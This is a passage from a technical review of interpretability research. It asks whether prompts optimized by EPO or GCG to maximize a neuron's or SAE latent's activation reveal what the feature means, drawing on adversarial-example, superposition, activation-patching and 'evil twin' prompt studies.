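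Substitution is a more direct check. For each position in a finished prompt, Thompson and colleagues used the gradient to choose 32 replacement tokens and measured the activation with each one. If even the least harmful replacement sharply lowers the activation, the neuron depends on that exact token. If only some replacements do, other tokens would also work there. A neuron in layer 2 depended on tokens near the end of its prompt, while neurons in layer 12 and especially layer 17 also depended on earlier words.

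Anyone can run the same check on a passage from a corpus, so part of the causal advantage comes from substitution rather than optimization. Optimization adds scale, because a full EPO run measures about 77,000 candidate texts, each of which tests what raises the feature's activation.

### The "example" neuron

The most detailed evidence for this view comes from neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B (L10.N5), which Thompson and colleagues targeted in sixty EPO runs. Almost all activations above 5 came from phrases that introduce an example, including "for example", "i.e.", "eg", "so if" and the Spanish "ejemplo". The neuron also responded strongly to misspellings such as "exmaple", and to "For example" split across two lines as "For exam" and "ple". The table gives the endings of some of the prompts.

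| End of the optimized text | Average cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| `, so for example` | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| `(i.e` | 4.95 | 5.37 |
| `(* ejemplo` | 9.66 | 7.64 |
| `Exsample` | 3.89 | 5.04 |
| `(ie example, if` | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| `for EX'd example` | 7.25 | 8.85 |
| `example f.ie.` | 8.02 | 7.43 |
| `(so for example` | 7.68 | 10.13 |
| `Thedate*KKril%). example,` | 8.16 | 10.16 |

A reader who didn't know the neuron could work out a good label from these endings, but not from the "dog" frontier. The misspellings and the Spanish word also rule out the simplest hypothesis, that the neuron detects one particular token. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that dataset examples could have shown much of this. They compared the optimized prompts with the 64 passages that activated the neuron most strongly in 500 million tokens of the Pile. The optimized prompts reached activations 1 to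 1.5 units higher without becoming gibberish, at an average cross-entropy of 4, which is normal for text from the Pile.

The corpus search missed stacked forms, such as "ie for example" and "example f.ie.". Writers hardly ever use two of these phrases together. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the neuron detects several phrases separately and responds more when more of them are present.

Suppose that earlier layers add one vector, $u_{\text{example}}$, to the activation when the text contains "example", and another, $u_{\text{i.e.}}$, when it contains "i.e.". If $w$ holds the neuron's input weights, its total input is roughly

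$$w \cdot h = w \cdot h_{\text{rest}} + w \cdot u_{\text{example}} + w \cdot u_{\text{i.e.}}$$

In ordinary text, usually only one of the last two terms is large. A stacked phrase makes both large at once, so the neuron's response rises. If a single earlier detector had merged all such phrases into one signal for "an example follows", a second phrase should add little. These two possibilities are hard to distinguish using ordinary text, which rarely contains both phrases. Optimized text is informative here because it combines them, and this is the best argument for optimized text that L10.N5 provides.

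The published activations support the idea only weakly. Thompson and colleagues write that combinations such as "i.e. for example" activate the neuron more strongly than the separate phrases do, but the prompts they list also differ in their other words. "Example f.ie." reaches 7.43, barely more than the 7.34 for the ordinary phrase "so for example". A proper test would keep the beginning of the prompt fixed and change only the ending.

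The two strongest prompts, neither of which ends in a stacked form, raise a different difficulty. One ends in "so for example", like the prompt in the first row of the table, but its activation is 2.8 units higher. Most of that difference must come from the preceding words, "Longlowball in percent apart used number". Calling L10.N5 an "example" neuron explains why the prompt ends in that phrase, but not why the words before it raise the activation.

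### Optimized text for SAE latents

Graham and colleagues consider SAE latents more precise targets than neurons. If they are right, text optimized for a latent should be easier to read than text optimized for a neuron, and it should agree with the latent's dataset examples.

Researchers tried this in 2024 on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 1 2B. They began with a GPT-2 latent that seemed to respond to text about legalization. On the first attempt, EPO produced a mostly readable prompt that activated the latent more than any passage in their corpus. But the corpus had only about 3 million tokens, so its maximum was easier to beat than that of the 500 million tokens Thompson and colleagues scanned.

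For Gemma, Cardoso and colleagues chose latents they had seen in earlier work and expected to be interesting. Most of the optimized prompts matched what the dataset examples had suggested. The latents included one for animals and animal shelters, one for the word "quite", and one for antonyms, which is active on "and" in phrases like "left and right". Some of the strongest prompts for "quite" just repeated the word many times. Cardoso and colleagues describe the prompts for these latents as moderately interpretable. The agreement is encouraging, but the researchers already knew each latent's label when they judged whether the prompt fitted it. In a blind test, people would see a prompt and try to pick the right label from several.

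The researchers had labelled one latent "something is prohibited", but the prompts optimized to activate it were mostly about meetings, so they concluded that their first interpretation was wrong. If optimized text reveals what a feature encodes, it should lead to corrections like this. The case would be more convincing with a further check on natural text, for instance whether passages about meetings activate the latent when they don't mention a prohibition. Without such a check, the researchers may have replaced one wrong label with another.

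The same work also documents an artefact. One strong prompt for a latent for repeated tokens contained "shenan", the beginning of "shenanigans", which wasn't repeated. The researchers suspected that the search had picked the token because the latent's direction strongly raises its logit. Gemma uses the same matrix to embed tokens and compute logits, so if a direction raises a token's logit, the token's embedding points partly along that direction. Adding the token could therefore raise the score without any repetition. The choice of score made this easier, because the researchers maximized the dot product with the latent's decoder direction and left out the SAE's bias and scaling. A prompt can score well on that measure without activating the latent to the same degree.

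Another artefact shows that text can recur across runs without being something the feature responds to. At the start of a text, Gemma gives high probability to a few odd fragments, including "increa", "secon" and "maneu". The fluency penalty favoured these fragments, so they dominated the openings of prompts for many latents. Putting the usual chat prefix, which opens the user's turn, before every prompt got rid of them. Recurring text is evidence about a feature only if it doesn't also recur when the same search has a different target.

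### How a corpus can mislead

Dataset examples, the standard against which critics usually judge optimized text, can also mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that the sentences that most strongly activate a neuron in one corpus may all seem to express a single simple idea, while those in another corpus suggest a different one. Someone who looked at only one corpus would find a neat label and see no sign of a problem. The same thing happened with linear combinations of neurons, so studying a direction instead of a single neuron doesn't avoid the problem.

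Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's embedding space and partly to the narrow slices of possible English that common corpora cover. The second cause supports the case for optimization, since a search over all texts isn't confined to one slice. If optimized text and dataset examples suggest different meanings for a feature, the corpus's narrow coverage may be the reason.

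The optimized text may still be wrong about the feature. Thompson and colleagues also ran EPO on random directions in Pythia-12B, fifty in each of seven layers, and it consistently found prompts that produced large activations along them. There is no reason to expect a random direction to represent a concept, so EPO's success in activating a target isn't evidence that the target means anything. EPO also compared less favourably with a corpus search on these directions than on L10.N5. Among prompts with an average cross-entropy below 6, those found by scanning 100 million tokens from the Pile tended to do slightly better than EPO's.

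### Whether unreadable patterns can be real

Defenders of the view can easily interpret legible fragments of an optimized text, such as "canine" or "example", but they also need a reason to think the rest is meaningful. The best one comes from work on images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that patterns that look like noise to people can be real regularities that a network has learned because they predict the right answer.

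With two classes, written as $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, they call a feature $f$ useful if its value for an image $x$ tends to have the same sign as the class. It is also non-robust if a small perturbation $\delta$ can reverse that relationship:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] > 0 \quad \text{but} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0$$

Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any feature that helps it predict the label, whether or not a person could see that feature. An adversarial perturbation would then work by changing non-robust features that the classifier uses because they are predictive.

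To test this, Ilyas and colleagues used the training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They chose a new class for each image, altered the image very slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled, with dogs labelled as cats and ships as frogs. They then trained a new classifier on it from scratch and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

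When the new classes were chosen at random, the classifier was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original data. In a harder version, every image of one class received the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The classifier still reached 43.7%. Since nothing a person can see in those images would help on the test, the classifier must have learned from the perturbations.

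Ilyas and colleagues argue that adding a prior to make an explanation look sensible can hide features that are meaningful to the network, a point that applies directly to feature visualization. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) also concludes that such features are useful for classifying natural data, however strange they look. If this also holds for text, some gibberish may accurately show what a feature responds to, and the more readable text favoured by a fluency penalty would leave part of that out.

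Several replies narrow the claim. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the perturbations might contain faint traces of ordinary visible features, and trained a linear classifier that could use only robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy with the random labels, so visible features account for some of that result. With the consistently wrong labels it reached 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so the 43.7% figure is the better evidence.

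Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some perturbations contain nothing useful for a classifier to learn. Nakkiran searched for perturbations that fool one network but not ten others trained on the same task. Under one standard limit on the size of the change, these perturbations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary attacks carried over to a new network 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with consistently wrong labels, the new classifier got 2.5% of the ordinary photographs right, compared with 23.7% when the experiment used ordinary attacks.

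In their *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept that such "bugs" exist and say they had claimed only that useful non-robust features exist and cause some adversarial examples. The case for optimized text needs a much stronger premise, because a researcher looking at one string of gibberish wants to know whether that string reflects something the model learned, and knowing that other strings do is little help. Nakkiran's summary is that the answer depends on how one finds the example. One point in favour of GCG is that it follows the gradient as ordinary attacks do and does nothing to avoid patterns that other models share.

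In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features are useful for anything besides the kind of training that produced them. They trained several kinds of model on images containing only those features. On Tiny-ImageNet, a network trained with labels reached 64.5% of its accuracy on the original images. The figure was only 14.1% for representations from a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and uses no labels. For robust features, the figures were 88.0% and 86.1%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, which weakens the claim that they reflect what is in the picture. This matters less to someone studying a particular classifier, because a shortcut the classifier uses is still part of what its features respond to.

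The reply most relevant to language models is about superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that an attacker can raise a target's activation by slightly activating many other features, each of which adds a little through its overlap with the target. In a toy model that stored 100 features in 20 dimensions, more superposition generally made attacks more effective, and training the model to resist attacks reduced superposition. Image networks trained to resist attacks were also easier for SAEs to reconstruct, which they take as a sign of less superposition, though they could not vary superposition directly in those networks.

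Gorton and Lewis argue that a new classifier can learn from mislabelled images because the perturbations consist of real, useful features in odd combinations. This explains the result of Ilyas and colleagues without assuming that the noise is itself a meaningful pattern. Applied to text, their account implies that a token may appear in a prompt because it activates another feature whose direction overlaps with the target's. Removing the token would lower the activation, so it would pass every substitution test, but it would still be a poor clue to what the target represents.

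The finding about images may not hold for text. Ilyas and colleagues made tiny changes to photographs, trained a classifier on them, and tested it on ordinary photographs. GCG and EPO can replace every token, and none of the studies described here tested whether another model trained on the optimized text would learn anything about ordinary text.

### What the view must concede

Even L10.N5 is an "example" neuron only in part of its range. Thompson and colleagues report that many unrelated prompts produce activations up to 5, and that the neuron responds mainly to example phrases only above that level. Optimizing for the highest activation misses the lower range, so the resulting prompts can't show whether those weaker responses affect the model's output.

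Some of the strongest prompts for neuron 1000 in layer 3 contain words for components, such as "nodal", "modules" and "subsystem". Others contain list markers like "1:" and "2:", and the word "depending" also has a strong effect. EPO exceeded the best dataset example, which had an activation of 4.6, but Thompson and colleagues still could not easily say what the neuron does.

A single run may also fail to find the feature's main trigger. The weakest of the sixty runs on L10.N5 peaked at 2.4, well within the range where the neuron responds to unrelated things, and a researcher with only that run would have had no reason to connect the neuron with examples. Among prompts with an average cross-entropy below 5, the best activation ranged from 0 to 8.6 across runs. Thompson and colleagues accept that the search may miss important kinds of text and that the strongest prompts may not represent how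 a feature normally works. They would like a search that deliberately looks for prompts activating the same feature through different earlier parts of the model.

Optimized text is evidence about what raises a feature's activation, but not about how later layers use the feature. For the feature that pushed the model's output towards war, even a very good search might have found only more sentences about business.

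## The case that it exploits directions natural text never uses

Researchers who distrust optimized text point out that a search whose only objective is to raise a feature's activation keeps any token that raises it. The objective contains no term for meaning, so a fragment like "shenan" can stay in a prompt for a latent about repetition without repeating anything.

Thompson and colleagues explain gibberish in the same way. Fluent language takes up a small part of the space of possible prompts, and without a penalty nothing keeps the search inside it. For example, a twelve-token text with an average cross-entropy below 6 has a probability of at least $e^{-72}$ under the model. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so there are at most $e^{72}$, or about $2 \times 10^{31}$, such texts. Since there are about $2 \times 10^{56}$ twelve-token texts in total, at most one in $10^{25}$ is that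 probable. The text that activates a feature most will be one of these probable texts only if fluent language is unusually good at activating the feature.

A text can be improbable without being misleading, so the critics also need to explain how it could raise a feature's activation without containing what the feature responds to in natural text. One of their two explanations is based on directions that natural text doesn't use, and the other on the overlap between features.

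### Unused directions

Suppose that an activation has only two entries, $h = (x, y)$. In natural text, $x$ varies widely. It is high when a passage is in French, and reaches 4 in the strongest passages. The other entry, $y$, always stays between −0.1 and 0.1. The feature is the direction $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, so its activation is

$$f = 0.6x + 0.8y$$

Within a corpus, $y$ never adds more than 0.08 to the activation. The strongest dataset example has an activation of at most 2.48, nearly all of it from $x$, so a researcher would label the feature "French". Suppose some odd string of tokens contains no French but gives $x = 0$ and $y = 5$. The feature's activation is then 4, for an activation ratio of 1.6. The search slightly favors such strings, because a unit of $y$ adds 0.8 to the activation and a unit of $x$ adds only 0.6.

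The same split works in any number of dimensions. Let $v_{\text{used}}$ be the part of $v$ that lies along directions in which natural activations vary, and $v_{\text{unused}}$ the part along directions in which they hardly vary:

$$f(t) = v_{\text{used}} \cdot h(t) + v_{\text{unused}} \cdot h(t)$$

The last term is almost constant on natural text, so the ranking of dataset examples depends only on the first term, whereas the search maximizes the sum of the terms.

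Training does little to remove the unused part of a neuron's weights. If a neuron's input is $w \cdot h$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ is a multiple of $h$, so a training step can change $w$ only along activations that training text produces. Where those activations are always zero, the weights keep their random starting values unless weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights, removes them. Geirhos and colleagues deliberately exploited unused activations by adding silent units to an image network.

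This explanation works only if gibberish can produce activations well outside the range of natural text, which researchers have to check for each model. The search is over tokens, not activations, so if no text can produce $y = 5$, the unused part of $v$ is harmless.

### Interference between features

The other explanation works even if natural text uses every direction. When a model stores features in superposition, their directions overlap, and each one contributes a little to the measured activation of the others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write this as follows. If feature $i$ is present with strength $a_i$ and has direction $v_i$, of length 1, then the activation is $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, and measuring it along the direction of feature $j$ gives

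$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The sum on the right is called interference. Suppose the target feature is absent, so $a_j = 0$, but ten unrelated features are present, each with strength 6 and an overlap of 0.1 with the target. The interference is $10 \times 6 \times 0.1 = 6$, the same value the target would give if it were present alone with strength 6.

Natural text seldom does this, because few features are present at once and their overlaps are as likely to be negative as positive. Ten features with random signs would typically produce interference of about $6 \times 0.1 \times \sqrt{10} \approx 1.9$, and all ten signs would be positive only once in 1,024 cases. A search keeps the tokens whose contributions are positive, so it doesn't depend on chance. Gorton and Lewis add that a model can learn a negative bias to cancel ordinary interference, but this works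 only while the total interference stays small. A bias of −2 would remove the typical 1.9, but it would also reduce both the false 6 and the true 6 to 4, leaving them as hard to tell apart as before. False activations in one layer also become inputs to the next, where interference can produce more false activations.

An overlap of 0.1 is high for unrelated features. Two random directions in the 5,120 dimensions of Pythia-12B typically overlap by about 0.014, so reaching 6 would take around 70 features of strength 6, all with the right sign. The search can reduce that number somewhat by choosing features with unusually large overlaps. The two cases also match only along the target direction. If the ten unrelated features are perpendicular to one another, their sum has a length of about 19, compared with 6 for the true instance.

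The best evidence for this mechanism comes from adversarial examples. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks became more vulnerable to attack as they stored more features per dimension, but it drew no firm conclusion about how far this explained attacks on real models. Stevinson and colleagues studied the link more precisely by training a linear network to name the class with the most evidence in its input. The network had fewer dimensions than classes, so its representations of the classes had to overlap. These overlaps determine which small change to the input is most damaging, so the researchers could calculate that change in advance. Attacks found by following the gradient had an average cosine similarity of between 0.92 and 0.97 with the calculated ones, compared with 0 for random changes.

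They also found the predicted patterns in vision transformers that had to pass their activations through a narrow layer before classifying an image. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not necessary. The experiments used small changes to images and synthetic inputs. GCG and EPO can replace a whole prompt, which gives them more freedom to combine features, but no one has measured how much of their gibberish is due to interference.

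One of the findings also weakens the argument that an optimized string reflects something real about language if it works on two separately trained models. In the linear networks, attacks transferred 98% of the time when the networks' feature arrangements had converged, but only 5% of the time when the arrangements differed. Correlations in the training data shape these arrangements, so two models trained on similar text could share the same accidental overlaps, and a string that exploits those overlaps would work on both.

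### Random directions in Pythia-12B

Thompson and colleagues ran EPO on random directions, which are a useful test of both explanations because training did not shape them. The activation of such a direction on any text is a sum of small overlaps with whatever the model does represent. As a baseline for EPO and the scan of 100 million tokens from the Pile, they measured how closely the model's activation aligned with each direction on 1,024 prompts of random tokens.

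Some directions are much easier to align with than others, so Thompson and colleagues measured each alignment in standard deviations above the average for random prompts on the same direction. With no limit on cross-entropy, EPO reached the highest alignments. It worked at every layer, though less well in the middle layers.

EPO's advantage over the corpus scan disappeared below a cross-entropy of 6. When Thompson and colleagues accepted an alignment three standard deviations below the maximum, the most fluent prompts EPO found were about as fluent as text from the Pile. So on these directions, the last part of the gain required unnatural text.

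High activation alone is weak evidence about what a feature encodes, because EPO finds strongly activating text for both meaningful and meaningless targets. An activation ratio above 1 is weak evidence for the same reason. Several common evaluations of SAEs, which supply many of the targets, have a similar weakness. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes work by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on these evaluations.

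The "example" neuron, L10.N5, did differ from the random directions. Even at normal fluency, EPO's prompts activated it more strongly than the best dataset examples did, although those examples came from a corpus sample five times as large. This advantage may be a better sign of a meaningful target than the maximum activation. So far the comparison covers only one neuron, and Thompson and colleagues used sixty runs on it, probably far more than on each random direction.

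### Small changes to the input of an SAE

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* that very small changes to a text can drastically alter its SAE latents, even though SAE training is supposed to yield cleaner targets than neurons or random directions. In Gemma 2 9B, a single well-chosen token could leave only 20–30% of a short prompt's most active latents in place. A different token could nearly double the overlap with the latents of an unrelated text. They could change the state of over 60% of the individual latents they selected, and they succeeded about 90% of the time when trying to switch a latent off.

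The model's own activations seemed to change much less. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on those activations, could still detect whether an altered prompt was, for example, harmful or about business. Across three models and four datasets, the share of cases they missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points.

Replacing a word with a synonym reduced the overlap in active latents by about 30%, so even harmless rewording affects which latents are active. But synonyms never switched off the strongly active latents that the researchers tracked. The search therefore produced changes that ordinary rewording did not, as critics of optimized text would expect.

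These results support the critics only in part. Each probe tested for one broad property. A business headline with one word changed may still be about business while mentioning something new, and a latent that becomes active in response is working correctly. Comparing the chosen tokens with arbitrary replacements, instead of synonyms, would help separate these cases. The search also could not activate the latents that were least active on a prompt, many of which probably never respond to anything. Li, Srinivas and colleagues suggest that such altered texts could help identify the unreliable latents, and they don't regard their findings as a verdict against SAEs.

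### The dispute over dormant directions

Researchers have had a closely related argument about activation patching. In patching, a researcher runs a model on one prompt and overwrites part of its activation with the value from another prompt. If the output changes accordingly, that part seems to hold the relevant information. To patch only along a direction $v$ of length 1, the researcher replaces $h$ with

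$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

where $h'$ is the activation for the other prompt. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warn that an algorithm searching for the most effective $v$ can build it from two directions that the model doesn't use for the task. One is *disconnected*: activations differ along it from prompt to prompt, but nothing later in the model depends on it. The other is *dormant*: activations hardly differ along it, but the output would change if they did.

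Their smallest example is a network that turns a number $x$ into the hidden vector $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second entry plus the third, which equals $x$. The first entry is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher patches in the value for an input of 5 along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The hidden vector becomes $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, as if the patch had replaced the input, even though the third entry is still 1.

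They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence says that Mary and John went shopping and stops after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model completes it with "Mary". The researchers patched between sentences that gave the names in opposite orders, trying to make the model prefer the wrong name. One direction they patched came from the neurons of a layer that earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and another came from the vector that this layer passes to the next. The table shows how much of the logit difference between the two names each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

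| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in the layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Best direction among the neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Best direction in the vector passed on | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing all the neurons' values slightly helped the model, but replacing only their component along a single direction removed almost half of the difference. Most of that effect depended on the direction's disconnected part, which has no effect by itself. The direction in the vector passed on to later layers lost little of its effect without its disconnected part, and Makelov and colleagues think it faithfully represents the order of the names.

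Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that such directions are common but reject the word "illusion". They see the directions as facts about how a network spreads information over many neurons. They also argue that the test rules out good explanations. In the small network, the third entry carries the signal, but its direction $(0, 0, 1)$ also has a disconnected part. When they removed that part and patched with the rest, the output rose from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5.

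Wu and colleagues got that figure by patching with the shortened vector that remained. If they had first rescaled it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output would have been 5. But the misleading direction would then have passed the test too, because this network's output depends only on the hidden vector's component along one direction. The toy example therefore can't show whether the test works.

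The reply is stronger on GPT-2. Wu and colleagues regard a patch that changes 4.2% of predictions as a failure to find anything, because the model gets 91.6% of these sentences right. They also show that the logit measure can mislead, since a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the logit difference without changing the prediction. Makelov and colleagues had argued in its defense that several parts of a model often share a task, so three components with effects of this size would together reverse the prediction.

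Optimized text cannot produce the most artificial of these cases, because it only produces activations that the model can compute from an input. In the small network, the second entry is 0 for every input, so the network could never compute the patched vector by itself. In each dispute, though, an algorithm rewarded for an effect may achieve it by a route the model doesn't normally take. Wu and colleagues say that anyone who wants to understand how a network computes should study the variation in activations that its inputs produce. Whether this favours optimized text depends on whether those inputs include gibberish, which the model can process but wasn't trained on.

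### When interference helps the model

Defenders of optimized text can reply that a model also computes with interference, which critics usually treat as noise. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress a record of which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of text, and then to reconstruct that record. When the networks had very few dimensions, or when training penalized large weights, they gave similar directions to words that tend to occur together. The presence of "December" then helped a network reconstruct "Christmas".

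Interference can even supply most of a feature's value. In a linear network with enough dimensions to capture all the variation in the data, the interference on feature $i$ is

$$\sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j = \big(1 - \lVert w_i \rVert^2\big)\, f_i$$

where $f_i$ is the feature's true value, measured from its average, and $w_i$ is its direction, which need not have length 1. If the squared length of $w_i$ is 0.3, the feature's own direction supplies 30% of its value and interference from correlated features supplies the other 70%.

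This changes the example of the ten unrelated features. If the largest overlaps are between related features, a search for large overlaps will tend to find related words. "December" would be a good clue in text optimized for a "Christmas" feature, even if it raised the activation entirely through interference. Overlap between related features would also help explain why optimized text so often contains legible fragments.

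However, the reply is weakest for gibberish. Prieto and colleagues note that interference aligns imperfectly with the true value when the correlations in a sample differ from those in the training data. In their network, the months' contributions to "Christmas" cancel out if all twelve months are present. Optimized text can combine words in ways that no training text does, so it may lack the correlations that made interference useful. The experiments also used networks far simpler than a language model. Stevinson and colleagues call it an open question whether networks mostly suppress interference or exploit it.

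In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Anthropic researchers Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe some connections between features as interference. They call these connections "real" because they affect what the model computes, but also "essentially noise" because they don't reduce the training loss and may increase it. They mention the hypothesis that these connections are one cause of adversarial examples.

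*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* demonstrated an interference weight in a trained one-layer transformer. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN", as in "ACETYLCHOLINE", promotes "utions" as the next token. "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection can only make predictions worse. It does little damage because other parts of the model outweigh it. Harmful and helpful connections occurred at every strength, so a connection's strength did not show whether it was useful. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output increased the model's cross-entropy by only 0.01.

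A search for text that activates a feature can use harmful connections as readily as helpful ones, and can find tokens where no other connections outweigh the harmful ones. Measuring the connections' effects on natural text helps to tell the two kinds apart. When the researchers ranked the connections from "IN" by their effect on the model's predictions across the training data, "utions" fell far down the list and "E", the correct ending, rose to second place. For other features, though, some harmful connections remained near the top.

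## Whether models process gibberish as they process language

The two views differ first on what happens inside a model when it reads gibberish. If gibberish activates a feature through the same internal steps as ordinary sentences do, a researcher can treat the gibberish as an odd-looking summary of those sentences. If the steps differ, the gibberish may have nothing in common with the sentences except that both activate the feature.

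Most experiments on this question search for a prompt that produces a chosen output, such as a particular sentence, rather than one that activates an internal feature. They use the same search methods, mainly GCG, but the different goal limits what their results show about features. A search for an output can stop once the model responds to the gibberish as it would to an ordinary prompt, while a search for the highest activation continues beyond the levels that natural text produces. Gibberish optimized for an output therefore probably stays closer to language. As in the path-similarity check on images, some similarity in the last layers is almost guaranteed, so similarity in earlier layers is more informative.

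### Evidence for a separate pathway

Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, compared how gibberish and human-written prompts retrieve facts from two small language models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b. One task was to name the continent a place belongs to. A human-written prompt put "belongs to the continent of" after the place's name. The AutoPrompt search found five-token replacements such as "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough". A third set of prompts consisted of optimized vectors that matched no tokens.

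The gibberish prompts retrieved the right answer more often than the human prompts did. In OPT-1.3b, the rates were 46.1% and 28.8%, even though the gibberish had an average perplexity of about 30,300, compared with 400 for the human prompts.

Kervadec and colleagues then compared which neurons the prompts activated. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was between 33 and 66 for prompts of the same type and between 13 and 26 for prompts of different types. A simple classifier could also distinguish any two types using the activations at any layer. They inferred that the models had "fortuitously developed a distinct pathway" for unnatural language.

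To find out what this pathway responds to, Kervadec and colleagues picked neurons that were often active on one type of prompt and rarely on the others, and looked for the words in Wikipedia that activated them most. In OPT-350m, the neurons typical of gibberish responded to numbers, symbols and programming terms such as "iterator" and "filename", while those typical of human prompts responded to ordinary words. Only four neurons in each model met the strict criteria for gibberish, though looser criteria gave similar results. The contrast was weaker in OPT-1.3b, where the gibberish neurons also responded to many ordinary words. Overlap between prompt types tended to be higher in that model, and they suggested that larger models might process gibberish and human prompts more alike.

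Prompts of one type may activate the same neurons largely because they contain similar tokens, which could also explain the low overlap between types. Human prompts for one fact are near-paraphrases that share many words. Gibberish prompts for the same fact also resemble one another, and in OPT-1.3b the similarity between two gibberish prompts' embeddings correlated at 0.89 with the overlap in their neurons. Comparing the human prompts with natural text full of symbols, such as computer code, would help show whether the low overlap is peculiar to gibberish.

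Another of their results is harder to explain this way. For two human prompts, the overlap in activated neurons predicted fairly well whether they would retrieve the same answers, with a correlation of 0.60 in OPT-1.3b. For a human prompt and a gibberish prompt, the correlation was only 0.13, so gibberish that activated more of a human prompt's neurons was hardly any more likely to retrieve the same answers. Kervadec and colleagues could not explain how neurons that respond to code and symbols help a model retrieve a fact about geography.

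### Taking the prompts apart

The same three researchers later took part in a study, *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024), that made gibberish seem less different from ordinary language. The team had Pythia-6.9B continue fragments of Wikipedia sentences, then used a variant of GCG to search for ten tokens that made the model produce exactly the same continuation, discarding the searches that failed. Their main test used 208 sets, each containing an original prompt, a gibberish prompt and the continuation that both produced.

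They began by deleting tokens one at a time as long as the continuation stayed exactly the same. This shortened 73% of the gibberish prompts, which lost 2.6 of their ten tokens on average. One prompt made the model write "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." After the deletions, little remained of it except "pulls", "Ryan", "critics", "embry" and an opening quotation mark. Nearly half of the deleted tokens were digits, punctuation, code fragments and the like, compared with a quarter of the tokens that stayed. Some of what makes these prompts look like gibberish is therefore probably there only because the search had to fill ten positions.

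The last token could almost never be removed. Most neighbouring pairs of tokens inside the gibberish prompts never occur in the Pile, Pythia's training corpus, but the pair formed by the last token of the prompt and the first token of the continuation was about as common as pairs in natural text. So the prompt usually leads into the continuation in an ordinary way, as an opening quotation mark leads into a quotation.

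Rakotonirina and colleagues then tried replacing each remaining token in the shortened prompts with each of 10,000 common tokens. About 76% of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. Half of the tokens had 15 or fewer substitutes, which were usually related in meaning to the original, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran". The researchers call such tokens *keywords*. Other tokens, which they call *fillers*, had many unrelated substitutes, including digits and pieces of words.

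Deleting a filler changes the continuation, so the model does not ignore it. The average token had about 303 substitutes out of 10,000, so a random replacement would preserve the continuation only about 3% of the time. This helps reconcile the finding with an earlier one that seems to contradict it. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2024) suspected that gibberish prompts were a few important words and a lot of noise. But when they replaced single tokens with a placeholder for an unknown token, the model's output generally changed more for gibberish than for natural prompts. A single arbitrary replacement can easily change the output even if a search through 10,000 candidates would have found one that preserved it.

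### One prompt, token by token

One of the shortened prompts from Rakotonirina and colleagues is `stylish 1876 painting escaped creditors Anne decides`. The table shows how Pythia-6.9B continued it, and what happened after two single replacements.

| Prompt | Continuation |
|---|---|
| `stylish 1876 painting escaped creditors Anne decides` | to sell it to pay off her debts. |
| `stylish 1876 painting escaped creditors Im decides` | to sell it to a wealthy collector. |
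| `stylish 1876 painting escaped () Anne decides` | to take a break from her work and go for a walk. |

- "Decides" is the last token. It calls for "to" and a verb, and all three continuations begin that way.
- "Anne" seems to supply "her", which appears in both continuations where "Anne" is present and disappears when "Im" takes its place.
- "Creditors" supplies the debts. Without it the debts are gone, and so is the sale.
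- "Painting" is the obvious thing for Anne to sell. It can't account for the sale alone, because it is still there in the last row.
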